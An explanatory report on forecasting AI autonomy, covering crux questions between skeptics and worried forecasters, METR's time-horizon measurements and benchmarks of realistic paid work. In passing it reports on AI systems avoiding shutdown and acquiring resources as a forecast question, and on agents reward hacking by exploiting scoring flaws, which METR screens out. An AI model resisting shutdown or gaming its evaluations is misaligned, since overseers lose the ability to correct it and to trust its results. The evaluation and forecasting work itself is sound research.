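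value of discrimination = gap now − [P\*(C) × gap if C + (1 − P\*(C)) × gap if not C]

The gap between two forecasts *p* and *q* is D[*p*, *q*] + D[*q*, *p*]. Since the two people may disagree about how likely C is, P\* is a compromise whose odds are the square root of the product of their odds. A positive result means they should expect to converge, and a negative one means they should expect to diverge.

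The best shared crux was whether METR, formerly called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find dangerous autonomous capabilities by the end of 2030. The group would have to conclude, from tests in real conditions or a close simulation, that the best AI models can devise effective plans for replicating themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down "in the wild". For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant, one of the two versions of this question was expected to reduce disagreement more than any other question with a deadline around 2030. The runner-up did so for seven pairs.

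The median pair were a skeptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the finding by 2030 | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, forecast now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe, if METR finds the capabilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe, if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The gap between Yael and Blake would widen after a "yes", because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all, and narrow after a "no", because Yael would become a little less worried. On the logarithmic measure, the gap is 0.493 now and would be 0.696 after a "yes" or 0.401 after a "no". Weighted by the compromise probability of a "yes", 22.17%, the average is about 0.466. Rosenberg and colleagues give the reduction as 5.35% and apply it to the 22.7-point gap, which leaves 21.48 points. Averaging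 the gaps in points directly gives about 21.7. On either calculation, the best question anyone found would reduce the disagreement by roughly one point on average.

Even that one point depends on Blake and Yael disagreeing about how likely the METR finding is. If both put its chance at 31.5%, the expected gap would stay at 22.7 points. In general, two people can expect to converge after learning whether an event happened only if they disagreed about how likely it was. Each person's possible future forecasts average to their present one, so if two people give the event the same probability, the difference between their forecasts also averages to the present difference. Learning whether it happened can then bring them closer in one case only by moving them further apart in the other.

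The two sides can disagree about a question even if its answer would change neither side's mind. The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that by 2030 the US government would require AI systems to be tested before deployment, while the median skeptic gave 10%. But neither would have changed their forecast of catastrophe, whatever the answer.

A single question can be enough to resolve most of a large disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues describe an imaginary pair who put the probability of catastrophe at 1% and 40%. Both think catastrophe is very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't, but one gives that growth a 1% chance and the other 44%. Learning whether the growth happened would remove over 99% of their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute was therefore too pessimistic, as a general rule, when it suggested that probably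 no single question would much reduce a large disagreement, since otherwise people would already disagree less. However, the real participants never found an event that they disagreed about so strongly and also interpreted in the same way.

### Popular topics and one-sided questions

Several often-debated topics were weak cruxes. Six questions were worth nothing to the median participant in either group. Besides mandatory testing, they included whether the US economy would grow by an average of 4% a year until 2030, whether AI would write review articles and top-ten apps on its own, and whether AI would become a partisan issue. Many participants did not see economic growth as clearly related to AI risk, and many did not find 4% growth very surprising. One pointed out that the US grew that fast in the late 1990s.

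A question can also score badly because of its wording. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems tend to seek resources and avoid shutdown as a means to other goals. But a question about whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this scored zero. One participant expected such papers anyway, and another said the forecast was "essentially meaningless" because so much depended on who was judging.

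The table gives the median results for some of the questions. Value of information and change in disagreement are percentages of the maximum, and a minus sign means that the two sides should expect to move further apart.

| By about 2030 | Chance of "yes": concerned / skeptics | Value of information: concerned / skeptics | Expected reduction in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds dangerous autonomous capabilities | 25% / 1% | 1.35% / 0.90% | 5.35% |
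| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 2.43% / 0.00% | −10.33% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 0.43% / 1.15% | 0.57% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 2.04% / 0.00% | 2.11% |
| Superforecasters expect a technology able to cause extinction by 2100 | 40% / 20% | 0.00% / 0.45% | 0.00% |
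| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 65% / 70% | 0.48% / 0.00% | −1.01% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 0.29% / 0.00% | −1.64% |

The concerned group mostly wanted to know about alignment and the people working on it. The skeptics wanted to know about lethal technology and about AI systems actually doing harm, for example by swinging an election. Each group's best question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Most skeptics would not have cared if alignment researchers changed their minds. That question would be very informative to the concerned group, but it was also the most likely to widen the disagreement.

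With 11 people in each group, the exact order of the questions means little. Rosenberg and colleagues resampled their participants to test how stable the rankings were. The concerned group's top questions were largely stable, but much of the skeptics' ranking looked like noise.

### From catastrophe to autonomy

All these scores measure how much an answer would change forecasts of catastrophe. A question can be a weak crux for catastrophe and a strong one for autonomy, or the reverse. The question of whether AI can reliably write 10,000 lines of bug-free code did not matter to the median skeptic's forecast in the study, but it would matter to somebody who doubts that agents can work unsupervised for long. A war between major powers would greatly alarm the concerned group, but it would not be evidence of what agents can do. The two groups hardly disagreed about long-run capability. The median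 skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains.

A later pilot survey came closer to the question of autonomy. METR (2025) and FRI asked eight experts and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would speed up threefold before 2029. They measured progress by effective compute, the extra computing power that developers would have needed to match a newer model with the older model's algorithms. A threefold speedup meant that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018.

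The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Participants then had to suppose that AI systems outperformed human researchers at month-long, open-ended research projects. The experts' median became 20.5% and the superforecasters' 18%, which narrowed the gap from 12 points to 2.5. Supposing that AI beat people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench had little effect, since many participants already expected that to happen by 2027.

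METR concluded that observing whether AI can compete on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. That is right if the answer is "yes", but a "no" could widen the disagreement. Nearly all the convergence after a "yes" came from superforecasters raising their forecasts, and someone who would raise his forecast after a "yes" has to lower it after a "no". Suppose that both groups gave a "yes" a 30% chance, and treat each median as one person's forecast. After a "no", the experts would still put the chance of acceleration at about 20%, while the superforecasters would fall to about 4%, so the gap would grow to 16 points. The answer could therefore change the superforecasters' minds but not the experts'.

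It is still the most promising crux anyone has found for this dispute, because skeptics about autonomy doubt that AI can do month-long, open-ended work. The survey also shows that a crux for one question need not be a crux for another. The superforecasters' median estimate was below 0.5% for each of four extreme effects on society, and the experts' was above 18%. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration did not close that gap.

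### The search that found nothing

In July 2025, Thomas Larsen from the AI 2027 side, Sayash Kapoor from the normal-technology side and Nicholas Carlini spent two days at CSET's workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future. They failed to find any, which surprised them all, according to the joint Asterisk essay. They disagreed "wildly" about the long term, but their predictions for the next few years largely overlapped.

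Given the arithmetic above, the two sides could hardly have found a question that would bring them together, because no answer can be expected to make them converge if they give near-term events about the same probabilities. Talking for longer would have helped only if they had found events on which their forecasts differed.

The two sides did disagree about later dates. The AI 2027 team thought that failures at simple tasks, such as booking a flight, would probably disappear within ten years, and plausibly within five, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected this to take much longer. A question about such failures with a deadline of 2035 might therefore have been a crux, though it could have taken years to resolve. The AI 2027 team has since moved its forecasts much earlier, so a new search might find disagreements about 2027 that didn't exist in 2025. At the time of the essay, the two sides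 were still working together on metrics that could distinguish the futures they predicted.

Forecasting panels also show the risk of choosing questions by their subject alone. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median expert expected AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. A worrier who assumed that superforecasters were the doubters and offered them this question as a test would find that they expected faster progress than the experts did.

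People can also agree on a number for opposite reasons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's late-2025 survey, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts for most questions. Their median forecasts for the capacity of the largest data centers in 2030 were 92 and 86 gigawatts. But some forecasters explained the building boom as a bubble, while others expected better agents to bring in far more revenue. A question about revenue from agents would be a better crux, because those explanations lead to different predictions about it.

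### A procedure for finding better questions

The following steps adapt these methods to a dispute about autonomy. They work best with a few people on each side who are willing to give numbers.

1. Agree on the ultimate question, with a date, and have everyone write down a probability. An example is whether, by the end of 2030, most large software companies will routinely leave month-long, open-ended projects to agents without human direction. If the two sides already give similar answers, they disagree about something else and should find out what.

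2. Interview people separately about what would change their minds. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, asked 24 people for events that were at least 10% likely and would shift their forecasts of extinction. The questions for 2030 that came out of the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms, although only eight forecasters rated them. Writing 75 questions was a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend developing only one or two per interview.

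3. Write each event as a question with a deadline, a success rate, a limit on human help and a judge. Then ask both sides to describe the least impressive "yes" they can imagine. One skeptic discounted the METR question because a model might have the three abilities in a "Yes, but only barely" form. If a weak "yes" would not count for someone, raise the bar before anyone makes a forecast.

4. Ask each person for the probability of a "yes" and for their forecast of the ultimate question after a "yes" and after a "no". Check that the weighted average returns their present forecast. If it doesn't, they should revise whichever number they trust least.

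5. Calculate the gap after each answer. Suppose that a worrier is at 70% on the ultimate question and a skeptic at 10%. The candidate is whether an agent will complete 80% of a list of month-long projects by the end of 2027. The worrier gives this a 60% chance, and would go to 90% after a "yes" and 40% after a "no". The skeptic gives it 10%, and would go to 55% or 5%. Their gap is now 60 points, and it would be 35 after either answer. Each of them would lose about 24% of their uncertainty, far more than anyone could expect from the METR question.

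6. Before discarding a weak candidate, change its difficulty or its date. If both sides give 80% to an agent finishing day-long tasks, try week-long ones, and then month-long ones, until their probabilities separate.

7. Discard the question if the probabilities still match, if neither side would move, or if the answer depends on experts whom only one side trusts. Put aside events that would change everything but that both sides consider very unlikely. They are worth watching for, but they will probably not happen, and then nobody will have learned much.

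8. Keep several of the remaining questions, and ask how people would respond to combinations of answers. Rosenberg and colleagues did not do this, so their results cannot show whether several small surprises together would have moved anyone further than the best single question.

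## Measuring the length of task an AI agent can complete

Claims about day-long and month-long tasks need a rule for measuring task length. METR uses the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and other METR researchers proposed the measure because it was unclear what high benchmark scores meant for real work. Their chart of time horizons against release dates became one of the best-known in AI. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people often share it to suggest that AI may soon replace many of the world's knowledge workers. The AI Futures Project has called the benchmark behind it the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

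### From tasks to a curve

METR starts with a suite of tasks. The January 2026 version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks: 157 from HCAST, five from RE-Bench and 66 very short ones. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each has precise instructions and a result that a program can score. Each must also be one coherent piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that 1,000 one-hour math problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could divide them up. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

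METR then pays people with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. For example, if two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours. If nobody tried or finished a task, a researcher estimates the time.

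METR then puts the model in a scaffold and tries it on a small separate set of tasks to remove spurious failures. Next, it runs the model six times on each task in the suite, with limits on time and on how much text the model can process. Some agents pass by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for this with language models, keyword searches and its own reading, and several people review the suspicious runs before settling the scores. The whole process takes at least one or two weeks.

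Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. With logarithms to base 2, the formula is

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*b* × log₂(*h* ÷ *t*)))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and *b* is the slope, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and the probability of success is one half. METR uses natural logarithms, but a different base would only rescale *b*. METR fits each model separately, choosing the *h* and *b* that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Similar tasks form families, and METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so 16 near-copies count as much as four unrelated tasks. To get a confidence interval, METR repeats the fit many times on random resamples of the families, tasks and runs.

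### The horizon at 50%, 80% and 99%

Solving the formula for task length gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

horizon at *p* = *h* × 2^(−ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) ÷ *b*)

An agent with a two-hour 50% horizon and a slope of 0.6 per doubling has an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, the number of times two hours must be halved. For 99%, the odds are 99 to 1 and the logarithm is 4.595, which gives 7.66 halvings and a horizon of about 36 seconds.

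| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 36 seconds | 99% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

These numbers are close to METR's original figures for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as relayed by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. That implies a slope of about 0.57.

A 50% success rate can include tasks that an agent always completes and tasks that it always fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learned which tasks the agent reliably completes could trust it with those tasks far more than a 50% success rate would justify.

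METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and to time people on. A few faulty tasks would also spoil the result, because if a bug makes one task in a hundred impossible, even a perfect agent scores only 99%. The 36 seconds in the example comes from extending a curve, and METR has found that agents fail at very easy tasks more often than the curve predicts.

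Skeptics ask for the figure anyway, because 50% is far below what anyone would accept from an unsupervised employee. Failures also accumulate. An agent with an 80% chance of getting each of ten separate tasks right gets all ten right about 11% of the time. With a 99% chance at each, it does so about 90% of the time. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. That is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the skeptic's question about how long those horizons are now. Even if the 99% horizon doubled every 4.3 months, it would take about three and a half years to go from 36 seconds to an eight-hour day.

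Some people think METR's fixed success rates are unfair to AI, since people fail at long tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead measures the longest tasks on which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period, and models would reach human level in roughly 2026 or 2027. But the result depends on which humans are tested, since a contractor new to a project may fail at something its regular engineers would finish easily.

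### How long an agent runs is a separate matter

The two hours in a two-hour time horizon are the time a person would need, so they describe the difficulty of the task. Many people misread them as the time the agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go and have less to look up. An agent working five times as fast as a person would finish a two-hour task in 24 minutes. METR doesn't report agents' running times, because they depend heavily on the company hosting the model and on the scaffold.

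The misreading can also make a weak agent look strong. An agent with a ten-minute horizon can run all night if someone gives it thousands of five-minute jobs, or if it gets stuck and keeps trying. A company's announcement that its agent worked for 30 hours without a break is therefore not evidence of a 30-hour horizon. Anyone claiming "week-long" autonomy has to specify whether the agent ran for a week or completed a task that would take a person a week.

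### Results from March 2025 to November 2026

In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* estimated the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at around 50 minutes. It found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The paper also offered an explanation of why models with superhuman benchmark scores were still not much help with everyday work, which was that they could do some tasks that take experts hours, but could reliably do only those that take a few minutes.

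For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 of the others. This raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Estimated horizons on the new suite were shorter for old models and longer for recent ones. The table shows 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
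| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The trend became steeper as a result. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so part of the faster trend comes from its choice of tasks. But the original suite also shows an acceleration, with a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 and 109 days since 2024.

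The suite soon became too easy, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the expanded version nearly saturated. That month, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon, after a correction in March, was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because an agent that passes nearly every task has few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, but she still thought it made her forecast look much too conservative. In January, when the best horizon was about five hours, she had expected it to reach 24 hours by the end of the year.

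Even the low estimate for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is too high to fit the slow trend of doubling every seven months. Starting from the 60 minutes that METR now gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that trend would have reached a little over three hours a year later, and Opus 4.6 came out within that year.

In April, the journalist Timothy B. Lee warned that the chart might soon be obsolete (*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. The result shows that the model was at or beyond the top of the scale, but not how far beyond.

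METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) used a new suite with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reported that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase per year. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about the January update, had already reported a tenfold yearly pace and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. On these figures, the pace has not slowed yet.

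### Objections, with METR's replies

The most important objection for this dispute is that METR's tasks are too clean. Real work includes many messy tasks, which have unclear specifications, depend on a lot of context, involve other people, or can't be scored automatically. METR agrees. It found in its first paper that agents did worse on the messier tasks in the suite, and later that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. It gives this as one reason an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs.

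The writer and investor Ramez Naam thinks the concession does not go nearly far enough. For *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), he collected internal figures from OpenAI and Google on how well agents do tasks from the companies' own work. At 80% success, the horizons were about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates derived from METR's chart for the same models were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam got these estimates by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and not from METR's own measurements. Critics have questioned the index and suggested that some of the companies' tasks were impossible. Even with a good deal of error, though, a factor of 33 would still suggest a gap. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) also reports that the company's models do worse on tasks from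 its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite.

METR's November update was partly an attempt to measure the gap. In one of the new tasks, models had to design an AI evaluation that METR could use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Still, Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. But METR has only a few such tasks, and Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

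A related complaint is that the people METR times start each task unfamiliar with the project, while a professional usually knows it already, so METR's figures probably overstate how long the work takes an expert. METR considers this fair because the agent starts unfamiliar with the project too, and it advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. If the engineers who maintain a program are three times as fast as METR's contractors, a 12-hour horizon corresponds to four hours of their time.

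The tasks also come mostly from software and related fields. METR has found similar exponential growth in other domains, but from different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. The growth rate measured in software may therefore apply to a field like bookkeeping, but the horizon itself does not.

The suite also has too few long tasks. Of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five, and no task was longer than 30 hours. METR has since added more. The extra tasks in the January version brought the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 down from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, and the November suite goes much further. But Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are also estimates, and when METR compared its older estimates with measured times,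 80% were within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest estimates probably rank so high partly because somebody overestimated them, and this inflates the horizons of the best models.

Last, the results depend on modelling choices, and this dependence grows as the suite saturates. In March 2026, METR found that its fitting procedure had mistakenly included a penalty on steep slopes. The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow, which made the 50% horizons of strong models too long. Removing it lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR then tested how much other reasonable choices would matter for recent models.

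| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Use a different curve | Down by up to 35% | Up by up to 100% |
| Leave out tasks that are public | Opus 4.6 down 40%; others mostly within 5–10% | Down for most |
| Treat all tasks over 8 hours as 8 hours | Down 10–15% | Smaller effect |
| Correct for noise in human times | Down perhaps 30% (0–60%) | Up perhaps 20% (0–50%) |

The curve can produce odd results. When METR took the data for Opus 4.6 and counted every failure on a task under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. This happened because, without the careless mistakes on easy tasks, the fitted curve dropped more steeply on hard ones. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

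The 40% drop without the public tasks could mean that the model had seen the answers, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. The drop came almost entirely from RE-Bench, whose tasks reward optimization, which Opus 4.6 is generally good at. Still, a handful of tasks changed the result from 12 hours to seven. METR correctly points out in defense of its method that nearly all these variations stay inside the published confidence intervals, which already account for the choice of tasks, and that this choice can move the result by a factor of two in either direction. But most of the alternatives lower the 50% figure for the best models, so METR's headline numbers from early 2026 are best treated as somewhat high.

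Outside statisticians have also questioned whether human time tracks difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, the assumption held up fairly well. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through the easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the chart probably overstates progress in those two years. The reanalysis gives less reason to doubt the growth since then.

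### From 16 hours to a month of work

A working month is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times as long as 16 hours, so a 16-hour horizon would have to double about 3.4 times to reach it. That would take between 14 and 15 months if the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, and almost 24 months if it doubles every seven. An 80% horizon of a month would take another 2.3 doublings, given the slope of 0.6 from the earlier example.

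| Doubling time | Basis | Months to a 50% horizon of 167 hours | Months to an 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 months | Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2024 | 10 | 17 |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | 12 | 20 |
| 4.3 months | Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2023 | 15 | 24 |
| 7 months | Original trend since 2019 | 24 | 40 |

If we count from May 2026, when METR published the 16-hour figure, an agent would succeed at half of such month-long tasks between March 2027 and May 2028, and at 80% of them between October 2027 and September 2029. People who agree on every measurement so far can therefore give dates two and a half years apart, depending on which trend and success rate they have in mind. Extrapolation gave similar dates when the first paper came out. In a discussion of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, one of its authors mentioned 2027 and 2029–2030 for a one-month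 horizon.

Errors in the horizons matter less here than errors in the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through METR's whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the 4.3-month pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could still be biased if METR assigned its best people to the hardest tasks, because the times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

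The table also assumes that every doubling takes equally long. Some worriers expect the doublings to get faster, since an agent that can plan a month's work may need few new skills to plan a year's. The author who gave the dates said the team left this speedup out of the paper because nobody could tell whether each doubling would be 10% or 20% faster. The assumed change in doubling time makes little difference for month-long tasks. With a first doubling of 4.3 months, the 3.4 doublings would take about 11 months if each were 20% quicker than the last, and about 18 if each were 20% slower. For year-long tasks, or 2,000 hours of work, the same assumptions give 17 and 55 months.

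## Grading agents on paid and realistic work

Time horizons are measured mostly on tasks that a program can score, and a program checks only what its author thought to test. Someone who hands over a job needs work she can use as it is, and if she plans to stop checking it, she also needs to know that the next piece will be just as good. A skeptic can therefore accept that an agent passes 90% of some set of automatic tests and still deny that anyone could give it the job. To find out whether the skeptic is right, evaluators have to judge the work as a buyer would and run the agent more than once.

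### Code that passes its tests and still gets rejected

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 SWE-bench problems that people have screened for unfair tests. An agent proposes a fix and a program tests it. In a real project, a maintainer reads the proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the main code. METR (2026) paid four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to do this for 296 AI-written changes, without telling them where the changes came from. The automatic tests had passed 265 of the changes.

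Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%. METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by this figure, so an agent at 34% scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Across all the problems, the agents' maintainer scores averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores.

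Some rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's standards, while others broke other code or did not fix the reported problem. METR does not conclude that agents can't write acceptable code, because each agent had only one attempt, while a human contributor would normally revise after the first review. METR also thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The gap between the share of changes that passed tests and the share that maintainers accepted seemed to widen by about 10 points a year, but this finding is weak because it is not statistically significant when the analysis includes only models that were the best available at their release.

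An earlier review by METR's own staff also found a substantial drop. It covered only one model and 18 tasks, but the tasks were much harder, with changes averaging over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the human solutions for the later study.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI has warned that programmers write a project's tests to check one specific change, so the tests can reject a different solution that works. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at failed fixes for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

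### The Remote Labor Index

Freelance work succeeds if the client accepts it. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark on that standard in *Remote Labor Index*. Most of them work at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, or Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers.

The researchers started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelancing site, and kept 43. They dropped physical work such as local photography, work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a site's search ranking, and work that graders could not easily inspect in a browser, such as back-end programming. Then they advertised in each category and hired 358 experienced freelancers, who sold them 550 pieces of past work for an average of $41 each. After several rounds of filtering and a few dozen additions from elsewhere, they had 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture,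 product design, animation, audio production and data analysis. Each project has a written brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the longest took over 100 hours. All but ten projects are private, so that developers cannot train on them.

Three people grade each agent's work against the professional's, and the majority decides. They ask whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as the commissioned work and whether it meets the brief at least as well as the professional's version. The percentage of projects that pass is called the automation rate. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that an agent's design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

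The graders agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but two graders who each accepted 2.5% of the projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. However, Mazeika and colleagues audited every deliverable that the graders had marked as successful. They expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. The projects it completed were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%, so it succeeded mostly on the cheaper ones. The later scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

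| Agent or model | Automation rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | Center for AI Safety |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | Anthropic |
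| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Anthropic |

The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months and nearly doubled with the last model. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) took this result alone as proof that Fable 5.2 can do tasks that were impossible before.

The rise reflects changes in the test setup as well as better models. By the time it tested Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety was giving agents a full desktop computer with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. It had also added a second agent that criticizes the work as a demanding client would before the first agent revises it. Nobody has published a test of the 2025 models in this setup, which would show how much the setup contributed.

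The kinds of failure have changed too. In 2025, graders found poor quality in 46% of the agents' work, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. Fable 5's failures were subtler. Its redesign of an engagement ring looked convincing at first, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. GPT-5.5, asked for a bathroom design, produced an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture supposedly showed was malformed and had no textures. Agents still couldn't do some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game. Anthropic's table gives only scores, so it doesn't show which of these faults account for the 58.7% that Fable 5.2 fails.

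The index also complicates predictions based on time horizons. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly on projects that took people longer, so it declined to calculate a time horizon. If two people bet on "month-long projects" without naming the kind of work, the choice of projects could affect the outcome more than their length.

### GDPval, and what a grader costs

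*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, covers more ordinary office work. It includes 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a spreadsheet, a legal document or a slide deck. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The experts rated the work of the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

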